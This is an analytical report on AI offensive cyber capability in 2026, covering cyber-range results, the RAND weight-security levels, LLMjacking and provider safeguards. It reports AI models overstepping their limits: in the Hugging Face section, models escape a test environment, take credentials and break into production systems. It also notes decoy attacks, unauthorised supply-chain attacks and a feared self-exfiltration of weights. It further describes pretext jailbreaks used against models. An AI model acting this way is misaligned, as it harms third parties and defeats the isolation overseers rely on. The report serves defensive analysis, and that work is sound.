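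Irregular concluded that Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets, but OpenAI gave it the company's highest cybersecurity risk rating, "Critical", which no earlier OpenAI model had received. The rating requires either working zero-day exploits against many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or new end-to-end attacks on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. In OpenAI's tests, led by outside or in-house experts, Astra broke out of a hardened browser's sandbox and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account. OpenAI doesn't say how much these experts guided the model, and their guidance could explain why its results differ from Irregular's. Irregular's result makes it doubtful that Astra could do the same to most well-protected systems in September, though it can evidently do it to some.

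### Simulated company networks

A cyber range is a simulated computer network that a model must move through as an intruder would. AISI's first large one, "The Last Ones", imitates a small, weakly defended company. The attack has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. The network had no active defenders or defensive software, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms.

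Finishing all 32 steps is much harder than finishing most of them. If a model had the same independent chance *p* of completing each step, it would complete the whole attack with probability *p*³². A 30 per cent success rate would require a *p* of about 0.963, and a 65 per cent rate about 0.987. Real steps vary in difficulty and a model can try again, so the formula is only a rough guide, but it shows how a seemingly small gain in per-step reliability can turn a model that usually gets stuck into one that usually finishes.

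That happened within about three months. In May, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts. It also succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts at "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on an industrial control system that no earlier model had completed. With only ten attempts by each version, the rise from three successes to six on "The Last Ones" could be partly luck. By July, however, the leading American models averaged 28.5 steps and the strongest finished six or seven times in ten, according to a joint British and American assessment summarised in *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026).

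The results also depend on how much computing the tester allows. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI's study of seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, found that performance rose by a similar amount each time the computing budget doubled, with no sign of levelling off. A model that fails a test might pass with a larger budget.

### A hardened network

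AISI spent five months building a more difficult range, "Zero Energy", with the American security company SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security. The range represents a company that does sensitive commercial research. It has separate corporate, management and research zones, a dedicated computer for administrators, protected internal traffic, and software that automatically blocks suspicious programs. The designers did not deliberately build a route through it. The model starts with access to the network but no passwords, and must gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research zone.

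AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that both models solved Zero Energy in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* recounts that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it.

| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Completed runs solved | 11 of 11 | 12 of 12 |
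| Median time | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost | $429 | $168 |

These results are very unlikely to be luck. A model that succeeded 78 per cent of the time would have only about a 5 per cent chance of succeeding twelve times in a row. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The Tarnbrook Freight example used a figure of $10,000 for a skilled human attack on a much easier target.

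According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the models formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test those hypotheses, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had never seen a model do original security research of this kind in its earlier ranges.

Zero Energy was easier than AISI intended. A configuration mistake let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into. AISI had also switched off some Windows protections, including one for stored passwords, because they did not work well in a simulation. The software lacked the autumn security updates. Some defences worked automatically, but no person or AI system was watching for intruders.

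In other ways, real companies are easier to attack. Zero Energy had no employees who might fall for a phishing email, and no forgotten old servers. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, says it may be more secure than many live networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own, though he doesn't regard the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. This seems fair, because although the configuration mistake let the models skip getting in from outside, a stolen password often lets a real intruder do the same.

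AISI has not yet published Zero Energy results for other companies' models. The best comparison available for the autumn is ExploitGym, another exploit-writing benchmark. According to noze's copy of OpenAI's results, Astra scored 42.4 per cent on it, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 (30.4), GPT-5.6 Sol (30.3) and Claude Opus 5 (22.0).

### The break-in at Hugging Face

ExploitGym was already well known because of an incident during OpenAI's testing. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its most capable models had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, during a test in which they had to develop exploits for the benchmark. Hugging Face was not part of the test. The models were running with reduced safeguards in an environment that OpenAI believed was isolated. They left this environment, obtained credentials, found a previously unknown vulnerability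 and reached Hugging Face's production systems, the ones its customers use.

OpenAI later concluded from tests that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the break-in. It paused some of its training for two weeks while it improved the isolation and monitoring of its systems. Astra was not involved in the incident.

Woodward and Rogoyski, of the University of Surrey, reject the description in many news reports of the models as having gone rogue. They argue that the models followed their instructions to find complicated paths through computer systems, and they blame the people who reduced the safeguards and failed to isolate the test. They are right that better isolation would have prevented the break-in, but a later experiment by OpenAI suggests that the choice of model matters too. The company surrounded the hardest ExploitGym tasks with decoy systems to see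 whether a model would attack those instead of solving the task. Sol tried to get into the decoys in 56 per cent of the tests, and Astra in none.

Astra's clean record in OpenAI's experiment may not hold in other tests. In September, AISI found that in its simulations, Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that others rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

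Similar incidents came to light at other organisations over the summer. Anthropic found four in which a mistake had left Claude connected to the internet during a security test that was supposed to be offline. AISI had one in which agents with internet access acted against real people and organisations. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI models were involved. AISI paused its riskiest tests until it had tightened its controls, and resumed most of them around the start of October (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, AISI, 2026).

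The Hugging Face case involved a real vulnerability in systems that nobody had built as a test, so it avoids the objection to every range that the designers may have made the network too easy. It shows that models could break into a working company in July 2026 without a person directing them to it. It doesn't show that an attacker has used models in this way, because no threat actor chose the victim or had a plan for the access. The models also ran on OpenAI's own computers without their normal safeguards, which an outsider would first have to get round. A single intrusion isn't enough to estimate how often such an attempt would succeed.

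### From a test to a campaign

An attacker usually has to stay hidden, and the models have improved least at this. Astra solved 52 per cent of Irregular's smaller exercises on evading detection and Sol solved 51 per cent, while Astra solved 100 per cent of those on network attacks and on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the NCSC observed in March 2026 that the models of the time were noisy and fairly easy to detect. Ranges do little to measure any improvement in stealth, because a model usually is not penalised for setting off an alarm.

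A real defender can also respond during an attack, for example by disconnecting a computer or changing passwords. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15 hours on Zero Energy, which would have given a security team plenty of time to respond if it had noticed the attack. The consulting firm Booz Allen came closer to these conditions by testing models on a defended network. It scored them on what security logs and intrusion sensors recorded rather than on the models' own reports. Only Claude Mythos gained full control, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking*. Booz Allen gave the models none of the supporting software that attackers normally add, so the others might have got further with it. But sensors only record an attack, and no published result yet shows how a frontier model performs against an experienced team that is trying to remove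 it from the network.

The tests also supply the target. In Zero Energy, the models knew which administrator's account they needed, whereas a spy who wants the designs of a particular drone has to work out which company has them and on which server. Finding a target is much less of a problem for a criminal who will attack any online shop, like the CAIRN user who gave agents a list of 1,200 websites.

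Attackers don't make money just by taking complete control of a network. The Zero Energy runs ended once the model had recovered a single administrator's scrambled password. A ransomware gang at that point would still have to disable the backups, find data that the victim would pay to protect, and collect the ransom. Models can find the data, as the Enron experiment showed, but in the ShinyHunters case people still made the ransom demands.

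## Can attackers steal a frontier model?

Testers switch off a model's safeguards before measuring what it can do in an attack. An attacker who stole the model's weights could also switch them off, permanently and in private. There is no public evidence that anyone has stolen the weights of a current frontier model. OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly protect their weights well enough to keep out most criminals, but probably not a leading intelligence service that makes the theft a priority.

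### What a thief would get

A model's weights are the product of everything its developer spends on computing, data and research, so a thief who copied them would get the model without paying to develop it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, cites estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The most powerful models now take billions of dollars of investment, according to Protothema.

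The thief would also escape the safeguards. Filters, monitoring and account checks run on the developer's servers, so they don't come with the stolen file. Refusal training is part of the weights, so it does come with the file, but it is cheap to undo. In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Ladish (2024), a former member of Anthropic's security team, says the research group he leads removed it from Meta's Llama 2 for a few hundred dollars.

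The developer also could not ban the thief or take the model back. If the Russian espionage group GTG-20006 had run a stolen copy on its own machines, it could have done the same work without Anthropic knowing.

A thief still needs computers to run the model, and engineers who can get it working without the developer's software. RAND says the thief also needs the architecture, the plan of how the model's parts fit together, but thinks it might be possible to infer this from the weights. Running a model costs far less than training one. RAND estimated that running the models of 2024 cost under half a cent per thousand tokens.

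A stolen model also goes out of date, because the thief doesn't get the next version. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says the leading American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of the major Chinese ones, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*. If so, a Chinese agency that stole a new American model would be at most about a year ahead of what it could get at home. That is still a long time to attack systems whose owners are only starting to repair them.

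Stealing a model would be most valuable before its release, when few defenders have had a chance to prepare for its capabilities. In early December 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned that undisclosed discoveries by AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption, although it did not consider the risk immediate or widespread.

### RAND's five levels

RAND interviewed more than 30 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government, and listed 38 ways to gain access to a model's weights. It also sorted attackers into five classes by their skill and resources, and described a level of security to match each class.

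| Level | Whom it can probably stop | Some of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and better hackers who attack at random | Commercial security products, two-factor logins, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, physical security keys for staff, outside testing |
| SL3 | Major criminal gangs, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Tight limits on who can reach the weights, software that lets staff use them without copying them, two independent layers of security |
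| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers, who can mount more than 100 a year | Limits on outgoing data built into the hardware, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most of the handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority | Weights on a completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

RAND defines SL5 more cautiously than the table shows, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop such operations. In 2024, RAND considered this level impossible to achieve.

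The experts also estimated how likely each class of attacker was to succeed by each route against an ordinary technology company with SL1 security. In an example from RAND's 2024 announcement of the report, an amateur might have less than a 20 per cent chance of finding and exploiting a vulnerability in the software that runs a model, while the best-resourced state would have more than an 80 per cent chance. These are chances for a single operation. If five amateurs made independent attempts, each with a 20 per cent chance, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 per cent.

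The same arithmetic explains the growing number of layers. Suppose an attacker has an even chance of getting through each layer. Two layers would let through 25 per cent of attempts, four about 6 per cent and eight about 0.4 per cent. Real layers are seldom fully independent, since an administrator's stolen password may open several at once. RAND also warns that strength against one kind of attack doesn't make up for weakness against another. Eight layers around the main copy of the weights don't protect a second copy that a researcher has left on a less secure server.

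RAND's classes reflect what attackers could do in 2024. SL4 needs so many layers partly because RAND expected states to have many zero-days and criminals to have few. Since then, GPT-6 Astra has found and used zero-days in tests. *Closing the AI Security Gap* (2026), an essay on AI companies' defences, argues that the strongest models may already rival some of the most sophisticated human attackers. A criminal gang with such a model could therefore do things RAND expected only of a state, and SL3 would stop fewer criminals than it used to.

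### Ways in

An outside intruder can use the methods that worked on Tarnbrook Freight. Attackers broke into the password manager LastPass by first exploiting a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer. A patch for that flaw had existed for more than two years. The hacking group Lapsus$ stole source code and 71,000 employees' login details from the chip maker Nvidia. Ladish points out that the group got in by deceiving people and used no zero-days.

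Fast updates and physical security keys stop much of this. For SL3, RAND mainly advises leaving a patient attacker less to attack, by keeping all copies of the weights on a few closely watched machines and running as little code as possible on them. If the weights can be reached only through a small, simple program, a security team has some hope of checking all of it.

A spy service can get access to a model without breaking in, by bribing or blackmailing an employee or getting its own candidate hired. RAND recommends having researchers work with a model through software that doesn't give them access to the file containing its weights, requiring more than one person's approval for sensitive actions, and cutting the number of people with access. The experts disagreed sharply about how far to cut. Some thought that weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to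 the low tens, while others considered such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

AI agents that work inside a developer's systems are a newer kind of insider. *Closing the AI Security Gap* warns that one might try to copy its own weights out. None is known to have done so, but the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face first escaped an environment that OpenAI believed was isolated. Developers that rely on isolation also need to test whether it can be broken from the inside.

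Attackers can get into a well-defended company through its suppliers. Ladish says the Chinese hackers who stole plans for the American F-35 fighter started with some of the less secure firms among the many that worked on it, then used that access to reach others. An AI developer depends on cloud providers, chip makers, contractors and thousands of pieces of outside software. RAND recommends that a developer keep an inventory of all that software and hold suppliers to the developer's own security standard. At SL5, a developer would use only software and hardware it made itself or got from an extremely reliable source.

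Attackers with physical access can get around defences designed for the network. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of the device it's plugged into. More advanced spies can pick up the faint signals that electronic equipment gives off. Developers can respond with guards, searches for hidden devices and a ban on phones near the machines. They can also use confidential computing, in which the hardware protects data even while a program is using it, so controlling the machine is not enough to read the weights. RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly that this was the right next step, though the technology wasn't ready for everyday use in mid-2024.

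OpenAI had adopted several of these measures by July 2025, according to Financial Times reporting retold in Babel's *FT*. It kept much of its technology on offline computers, put fingerprint scanners on some doors and blocked all internet connections it had not specifically approved.

### Getting a terabyte out

A frontier model's size helps defenders because the weights take time to copy, whereas a thief can photograph a secret memo in a second. The following figures are illustrative and don't describe any particular model.

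If a model has a trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) and each takes up one byte, the file is 10¹² bytes, or one terabyte. Sending it out at 10 megabytes a second would take 10¹² ÷ 10⁷ = 100,000 seconds.

| Speed of outgoing data | Time to copy one terabyte |
|---|---|
| 100 megabytes a second | 2.8 hours |
| 10 megabytes a second | 28 hours |
| 1 megabyte a second | 11.6 days |
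| 0.1 megabytes a second | 116 days |

The thief could finish overnight at the top speed, but at one megabyte a second the theft would take more than a week, and the security team would have that long to notice that a server is sending out far more data than it should.

A limit like this would still let the model answer customers in text, because text is very compact. Suppose a server produces 10,000 tokens a second, at about four bytes each, or 0.04 megabytes a second. A limit of 0.1 megabytes a second would give the server more than twice what it needs, while a thief would have to wait nearly four months. Images, audio and video need much more bandwidth.

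A thief who controlled a hundred such servers could speed this up by taking a different hundredth of the file from each. The theft would then take about 28 hours, so the developer has to limit the servers' combined traffic as well. Storing each parameter less precisely, in half a byte, would halve the time but reduce the model's quality somewhat. An employee who can copy the weights onto a portable drive doesn't need a network connection.

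RAND's experts argued heatedly about these limits. Some thought them extremely useful, with almost no side effects, while others thought they would fail to stop thieves and badly hamper legitimate work. The arithmetic supports the first view for a server that only returns text. Limits are harder to apply to research machines, because researchers often have to move large files. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, Anthropic already restricts outgoing bandwidth, but it does so in its network, whereas SL4 requires the limit to be built into the hardware. An intruder who took over the network equipment might be able to lift Anthropic's limit.

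A thief can easily store the stolen file but needs special equipment to run it. Eight AI accelerators (the chips that run large models) with 141 gigabytes of memory each hold 1,128 gigabytes in total, which is enough for the weights plus 128 gigabytes for the requests being processed. Seven would hold only 987 gigabytes, slightly too little for the weights. A successful ransomware gang could afford eight accelerators. A state that wanted thousands of agents working at once would need many more, but it is also more likely to have them.

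Limits on outgoing data don't protect a developer's other secrets. RAND points out that a model's architecture takes up so little space that an engineer could memorize it and leave. The same is largely true of training methods, which a rival with its own computing power might value more than the weights of a model that will soon be out of date.

### Has anyone done it?

People often use "stolen" for several different things. In a theft, an outsider or insider takes weights that the developer was trying to keep secret. In a leak, the weights get out through someone who has a copy, without the developer's permission but not necessarily through a break-in. Some developers publish their weights deliberately, and RAND says there is then no point in guarding individual copies. Distillation, which trains a new model on another model's answers, copies some of the original model's abilities but not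 its weights.

RAND knew of at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. The other incidents in this table come from *Closing the AI Security Gap*.

| Date | What happened | What outsiders got |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Meta's LLaMA leaked online | The weights |
| 2023 | A hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system | Information about its technology |
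| January 2024 | The head of the French company Mistral confirmed the "leak" of a new model | The weights |
| March 2026 | Anthropic set up its website's publishing system wrongly | Early information about Claude Mythos Preview |
| March 2026 | Anthropic exposed the source code of Claude Code by mistake | The code of an application |
| April 2026 | Unauthorised users reached Mythos Preview through a contractor's access | Use of the model, but not its weights |

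The April incident came closest to what developers fear, the theft of a model's weights. The outsiders gained access to Mythos Preview through a supplier on the day of its limited release. But they were using the model on Anthropic's servers, so Anthropic could shut them out, which it couldn't have done if they had taken the weights.

Criminals have also tried to reach unreleased models, as GTG-50020 did without success.

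The lack of any confirmed theft is fairly good evidence that criminals haven't stolen a frontier model, because a gang that had one would probably sell it, publish it or demand a ransom for it, and somebody would notice. It is weak evidence that states haven't, because they would have every reason to keep a theft secret. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the great majority of top-level state operations they knew of had never become public. Ladish draws the same conclusion from leaked NSA records, in which most of the listed targets never appeared in any public report of a hack.

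### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

In February 2024, Ladish guessed that most AI companies were somewhere between SL2 and SL3. RAND's report that May listed urgent measures, including keeping fewer copies of the weights, giving fewer people access to them and running programmes to catch insiders. None was in wide use, and RAND thought companies could put all of them in place within a year.

Two and a half years later, on 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at SL3 or slightly below it. The report cited security assessments and two people familiar with the matter. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* notes that Reuters could not verify the story. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, said they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", according to Free Press Journal's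 *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026).

The rating is believable despite the anonymous sources. *Closing the AI Security Gap* had put the leading companies at about SL3 earlier in the year. In an August risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that its security could not reliably stop sophisticated insiders or government hackers using advanced techniques, and said that no other leading developer had reached the necessary level either. The rating is approximate, because RAND did not design its levels as a formal test and its experts disagreed about what SL3 should include.

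A company can also be ahead on some measures and behind on others. Anthropic allows only approved programs to run on its systems, which RAND first requires at SL4. But a company slightly below SL3 has gaps in the defences meant for criminal gangs and disgruntled employees, so the rating does not rule out theft by attackers other than states.

The Israeli news site ynet points out that the Financial Times account contained no evidence that Chinese hackers had stolen OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. OpenAI responded that model security was among its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools. Anthropic said that defending the most powerful models against states was a matter of national security and needed both government and industry.

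Anthropic had already delayed its next frontier model. On 30 November, Amodei announced that pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, would begin in January instead of November. The delay was meant to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it acts on the values and intentions its developer wants. In *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, Rojas (2026) reports that no particular incident prompted the decision, and that Anthropic has continued its smaller-scale research, which will make up some of the lost time. The company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

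According to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*, Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It has also replaced some outside software with its own and set up restricted computing environments for its most sensitive weights. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and is moving over 100 more.

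A count of 18,000 fixes is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the flaws were or how many remain, but it does show how much a company still had to repair after years of thinking about weight theft. The transfer of staff is easier to judge, because a company in a race gave up work those people could have done on its next model.

### Is a higher level worth the cost?

Arnold called for much stronger protection in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (2025). He argued that secure data centres and supply chains take years to build while the models improve within months, so a country that waits for proof of danger will start too late. He rejected the view that AI companies' own interests would lead them to do enough.

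Companies have good reason to protect a product worth billions. Ladish thinks this might get them to SL3, and a few of them to SL4, but he doubts it would get any to SL5. He says RAND's work suggested that the research needed for SL5 could take as long as five years, and his own rough guess is that SL5 would cost about a third of an AI company's budget. If only one company paid for SL5, it would fall behind its rivals, even if the cost were much lower.

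Anthropic's six-week delay equals between 12 and 23 per cent of a lead of 6 to 12 months over Chinese developers. A theft straight after training would erase the whole lead. Counting only that lead, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of such a theft by at least 12 to 23 percentage points. That is a lot to expect from six weeks' work, but the real threshold is lower because the repairs will also protect later models, some of the time goes towards alignment, and the smaller-scale research recovers part of the loss.

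The calculation leaves out the other developers. Amodei says that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's models became impossible to steal, a spy service could steal a nearly equivalent one from whichever competitor had the weakest security. Much of the benefit of higher security therefore depends on all the leading companies having it, which is the best argument for making it compulsory.

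Anthropic's own policy reflects this difficulty. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the 2026 version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it handles dangerous capabilities, recommends SL4 for the whole industry without committing Anthropic to reach it alone. He argues that a company in the lead should at least match the rules it wants for everyone. In his November essay, Amodei called for laws that would block the training or deployment of models past certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had also improved, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who led intelligence operations at the NSA, also thinks the government should require AI companies to do much more.

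Governments can offer help as well as rules. Rosen wants AI companies to have access to classified threat assessments and to specialists who know how foreign services operate. RAND expected that reaching SL5 would probably require help from national security agencies. These agencies know more about state hackers than any company does. Their help would improve a company's chances of protecting its weights but wouldn't make the weights safe, because governments get hacked too. Chinese hackers stole 22 million personnel records from the American government, including the private details that people disclose to get a security clearance.

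Tighter security would also make AI companies more closed. When OpenAI was developing its o1 model, staff had to check that a colleague belonged to the project before talking about it in a shared office. Researchers who can't discuss their work miss each other's mistakes and ideas. Babel notes a concern about growing xenophobia at American technology companies, which employ many skilled people of Asian origin. Outside scrutiny could suffer too. Amodei wants independent evaluators inside AI companies to have the same access as employees, while RAND wants fewer people to have access to the weights. Both are possible if evaluators can test a model without being able to copy it, but somebody has to build and check the software for this.

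*Closing the AI Security Gap* proposes starting with the models that companies use only internally, and protecting the riskier ones to roughly SL4. These include versions without refusal training and versions that researchers have trained to misbehave. They are among the most useful models for an attacker to steal, and a company can isolate them without cutting off its customers. The restrictions would mainly inconvenience the company's own researchers, and the essay suggests consulting them first so that they find the new rules acceptable.

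This is the most practical of the proposals, but SL4 would not necessarily stop a top-priority operation by a leading state, and Ladish expects the top AI companies to be targets of such operations. RAND's experts disagreed about whether any level of security would. Some thought SL3 was enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable ones. Until someone builds an SL5 system that can serve customers over the internet, a company that sells access to its best model has to accept some risk that a determined state will steal it.

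## How do attackers get the use of models they cannot steal?

Most attackers only need to send a model requests and get answers back, so they don't need its weights. A developer that sells access has to let strangers do this. Attackers use stolen access or give a false story, and they have found ways around the filters, bans and identity checks meant to stop them.

### How LLMjacking works

A company that builds AI into its software usually reaches the model through an API, an interface through which one program sends requests to another. The company's software identifies itself with a key, a long string of characters. The provider bills the key's owner, so anyone who copies the key can use the model at the owner's expense.

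Researchers at the security company Sysdig coined the word LLMjacking in May 2024, after finding intruders who broke into a system through a known flaw, stole the owner's Amazon cloud credentials and tried to use them to access Claude. According to The Hacker News' *Researchers Uncover 'LLMjacking' Scheme Targeting Cloud-Hosted AI Models* (2024), Sysdig estimated that such an attack could cost the victim over $46,000 a day. By 2026, charges had passed $100,000 in a single day in some cases that Google's Mandiant unit investigated, and they reached $1 million in the worst case.

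Suppose Tarnbrook Freight adds an AI assistant to its booking site, and the contractor who builds it posts the code on GitHub with the API key still in it. A thief who searches public code for keys finds it and sends a few tiny requests to check that it works. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) describes one group in Google's investigations that worked this way. More often, the thieves started with a stolen credential for the victim's cloud account. Such a credential is more useful than a single key because it may let the thief create new keys and switch on services the victim never ordered.

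The thief then tries to expand the access and make it harder to revoke. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* describes an attacker who signed victims up to pay-as-you-go agreements, chose premium models and kept creating and deleting short-lived accounts to get round usage limits. The attacker also checked the billing page to see how much this was costing the victim. Other thieves created accounts so they could return later, including one account disguised as an internal tool for optimising bills. The National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow* summarises a case in which an intruder got in with a leaked GitHub token, set up AI services and powerful computers at the victim's expense, and then sought more graphics processors.

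Some thieves use stolen access themselves, while others supply it to what Google calls LLM mixers, underground services that pool and resell it. Mixers charge between $0.10 and $25 per million tokens, according to Help Net Security. One of them, Jet Night, offers unlimited use for about $60 a month, while a comparable legitimate subscription costs $100 to $250. A thief who supplied Jet Night with keys made more than 500,000 calls to AI models in under eight hours and left the victim with nearly $1 million in charges.

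Google infers from the low price that Jet Night can profit only by using stolen keys. The price alone wouldn't prove this, since a reseller can also split legitimate accounts among many users, but the victim's bill makes it hard to doubt. Jet Night has also announced several outages, probably because victims noticed the theft and cancelled their keys.

Nobody knows how much of this stolen access goes into cyberattacks. Many of Jet Night's customers may just want cheap help with programming. Some attackers certainly use stolen access, including the French-speaking hacktivist in Anthropic's September report. $1 million worth of tokens would pay for 20,000 break-ins at the busiest CAIRN user's estimated cost of $50 each. Premium models cost more per token, so the true number would be lower. But an attacker who pays nothing for tokens can let agents fail for much longer.

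The number of thieves looking for access is also uncertain. Cohen and Fogel (2026) report in *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* that decoy AI systems set up by their company, Pillar Security, recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026. Decoys attract automated scans, so this shows that thieves searched widely but not how many real companies they robbed. According to Google, as cited by The National CIO Review, average prices for stolen AI accounts and developer credentials more than doubled in 2026, which is another sign of demand.

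Large thefts should be easy for the victim to notice. Business Standard (2026), citing the security company CrowdStrike, describes a case with nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes. Google recommends spending caps and budget alerts that go to the security team as well as the finance department, according to ITWeb's *LLMJacking raises the stakes in cyber security*. A cap would have prevented the $1 million bills, but it would do little against a spy who sends a few hundred requests a day from the account of a company that sends a million.

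### Why stolen access hides the attacker

A provider investigating a suspicious account normally starts with the customer's name, payment details and internet address. When the access is stolen, the name and payment details belong to the victim, and the address may too. In the mass password theft that took under six hours, the attacker ran the agents inside a cloud system it had already broken into. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* notes that the traffic looked legitimate because it came from the victim's own addresses.

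A mixer makes attackers harder to identify because it sends many people's requests through one service, sometimes spread over many accounts. The provider cannot easily tell which requests belong together. Even if investigators trace the traffic to the mixer, they still have to find out who paid it. Banning a stolen account cuts off the victim's business as well as the thief.

The provider can still read the requests, so stolen access hides who the attacker is better than what the attacker is doing. Anthropic, for example, described the hacktivist's targets and methods in detail. A mixer's customers also have to trust a criminal with everything they send through it, which a careful intelligence service might not want to do.

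### Lying to the model

An attacker with an ordinary account has to get past refusal training and filters, usually by presenting harmful work as legitimate, as GTG-1002 did. Google found that another group, UNC2814, invented a story about security research to get Gemini's help looking for flaws in routers and other devices. An attacker can also claim to be a student. Two members of the Changsha group in Anthropic's September report really were undergraduates, so checking that claim would not have exposed them.

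These stories are hard to disprove because attackers and defenders ask the same questions. Suppose Tarnbrook's IT manager pastes in the booking form's code and asks whether a visitor could use the form to run a program on the server. An attacker with a copy of the code would ask the same question and need the same answer. The manager has permission to test the server, but it is in a contract or an email that the model has never seen. If an attacker forges one, the model has no good way to check it.

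Anthropic therefore sorts requests mainly by how much they would help an attacker compared with a defender. It published the categories for Fable 5 in the summer of 2026.

| Category | Examples | What Fable 5's filters should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, hiding from security software, sabotaging power or water supplies | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, moving through a network | Block until Anthropic can limit access to known legitimate users |
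| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can find | Allow many requests, block a large fraction |
| Benign | Repairing known flaws, installing patches, analysing malware | Allow |

Even the first row includes work that defenders do. For instance, a penetration tester may need to find out whether an intruder could get past the company's security software. The border between the second and third rows also moves. Anthropic wants to block Fable from finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find, so a request that is high-risk today may become low-risk once a competitor's model can find the same flaws.

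Some criminals prefer to buy a model without restrictions, and sellers claim to have built one. Google reported in February 2026 that Xanthorox, which was advertised as an independent model, actually ran on commercial ones. TechRadar describes a similar case from Google's work on LLMjacking, in which an attacker used hijacked cloud accounts to offer access to several frontier models under the name D1337-KAIROS.

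Such a product depends on the companies whose models it runs on, which can still see the requests and close the accounts. A seller who runs an open-weight model with its safeguards removed avoids this dependence. Buyers can't easily tell which model they are using.

### What providers do about it

The filters in Anthropic's table are classifiers, smaller AI systems that read the main model's inputs and outputs and block what looks dangerous. They can miss malicious requests and block legitimate ones. Because most people who ask about security mean no harm, most of the requests that even an accurate classifier blocks may be legitimate. Suppose that 1 per cent of a million security requests are malicious, and that a classifier catches 95 per cent of these while wrongly blocking 5 per cent of the others. It would block 9,500 malicious requests and 49,500 legitimate ones.

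*Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Anthropic deliberately gave the model's classifiers a "safety margin". They block many requests that are probably harmless, so that someone who gets slightly past them still reaches only harmless material. With this margin, a trick that unlocks one narrow task is much less serious than a universal jailbreak, which unlocks a whole class of harmful tasks. Testers spent thousands of hours looking for a universal jailbreak before Fable 5's release, and no one had found one by the end of June. Anthropic expects that someone will probably find one eventually.

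None of the cyber operations in Anthropic's September report used Fable or Mythos, which is also what one would expect if the safeguards worked. But Fable had been on general sale for only about two months when the last of those cases ended, and the attackers were getting good enough results with weaker models. The only effect of strong classifiers on the best model may be that criminals use the second best.

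Providers ban accounts after misuse has begun. A ban interrupts the operation and takes away the attacker's account, which matters more if accounts are hard to replace. Google's May report describes one Chinese group that tried a program meant to register premium accounts automatically and pass the text-message checks meant to prevent this. Another pooled accounts from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI behind a single relay, so that losing one made little difference. Google suggests that providers look for the network traces such relays leave, which would let them find many linked accounts at once. There is no good public figure for how many banned users come back.

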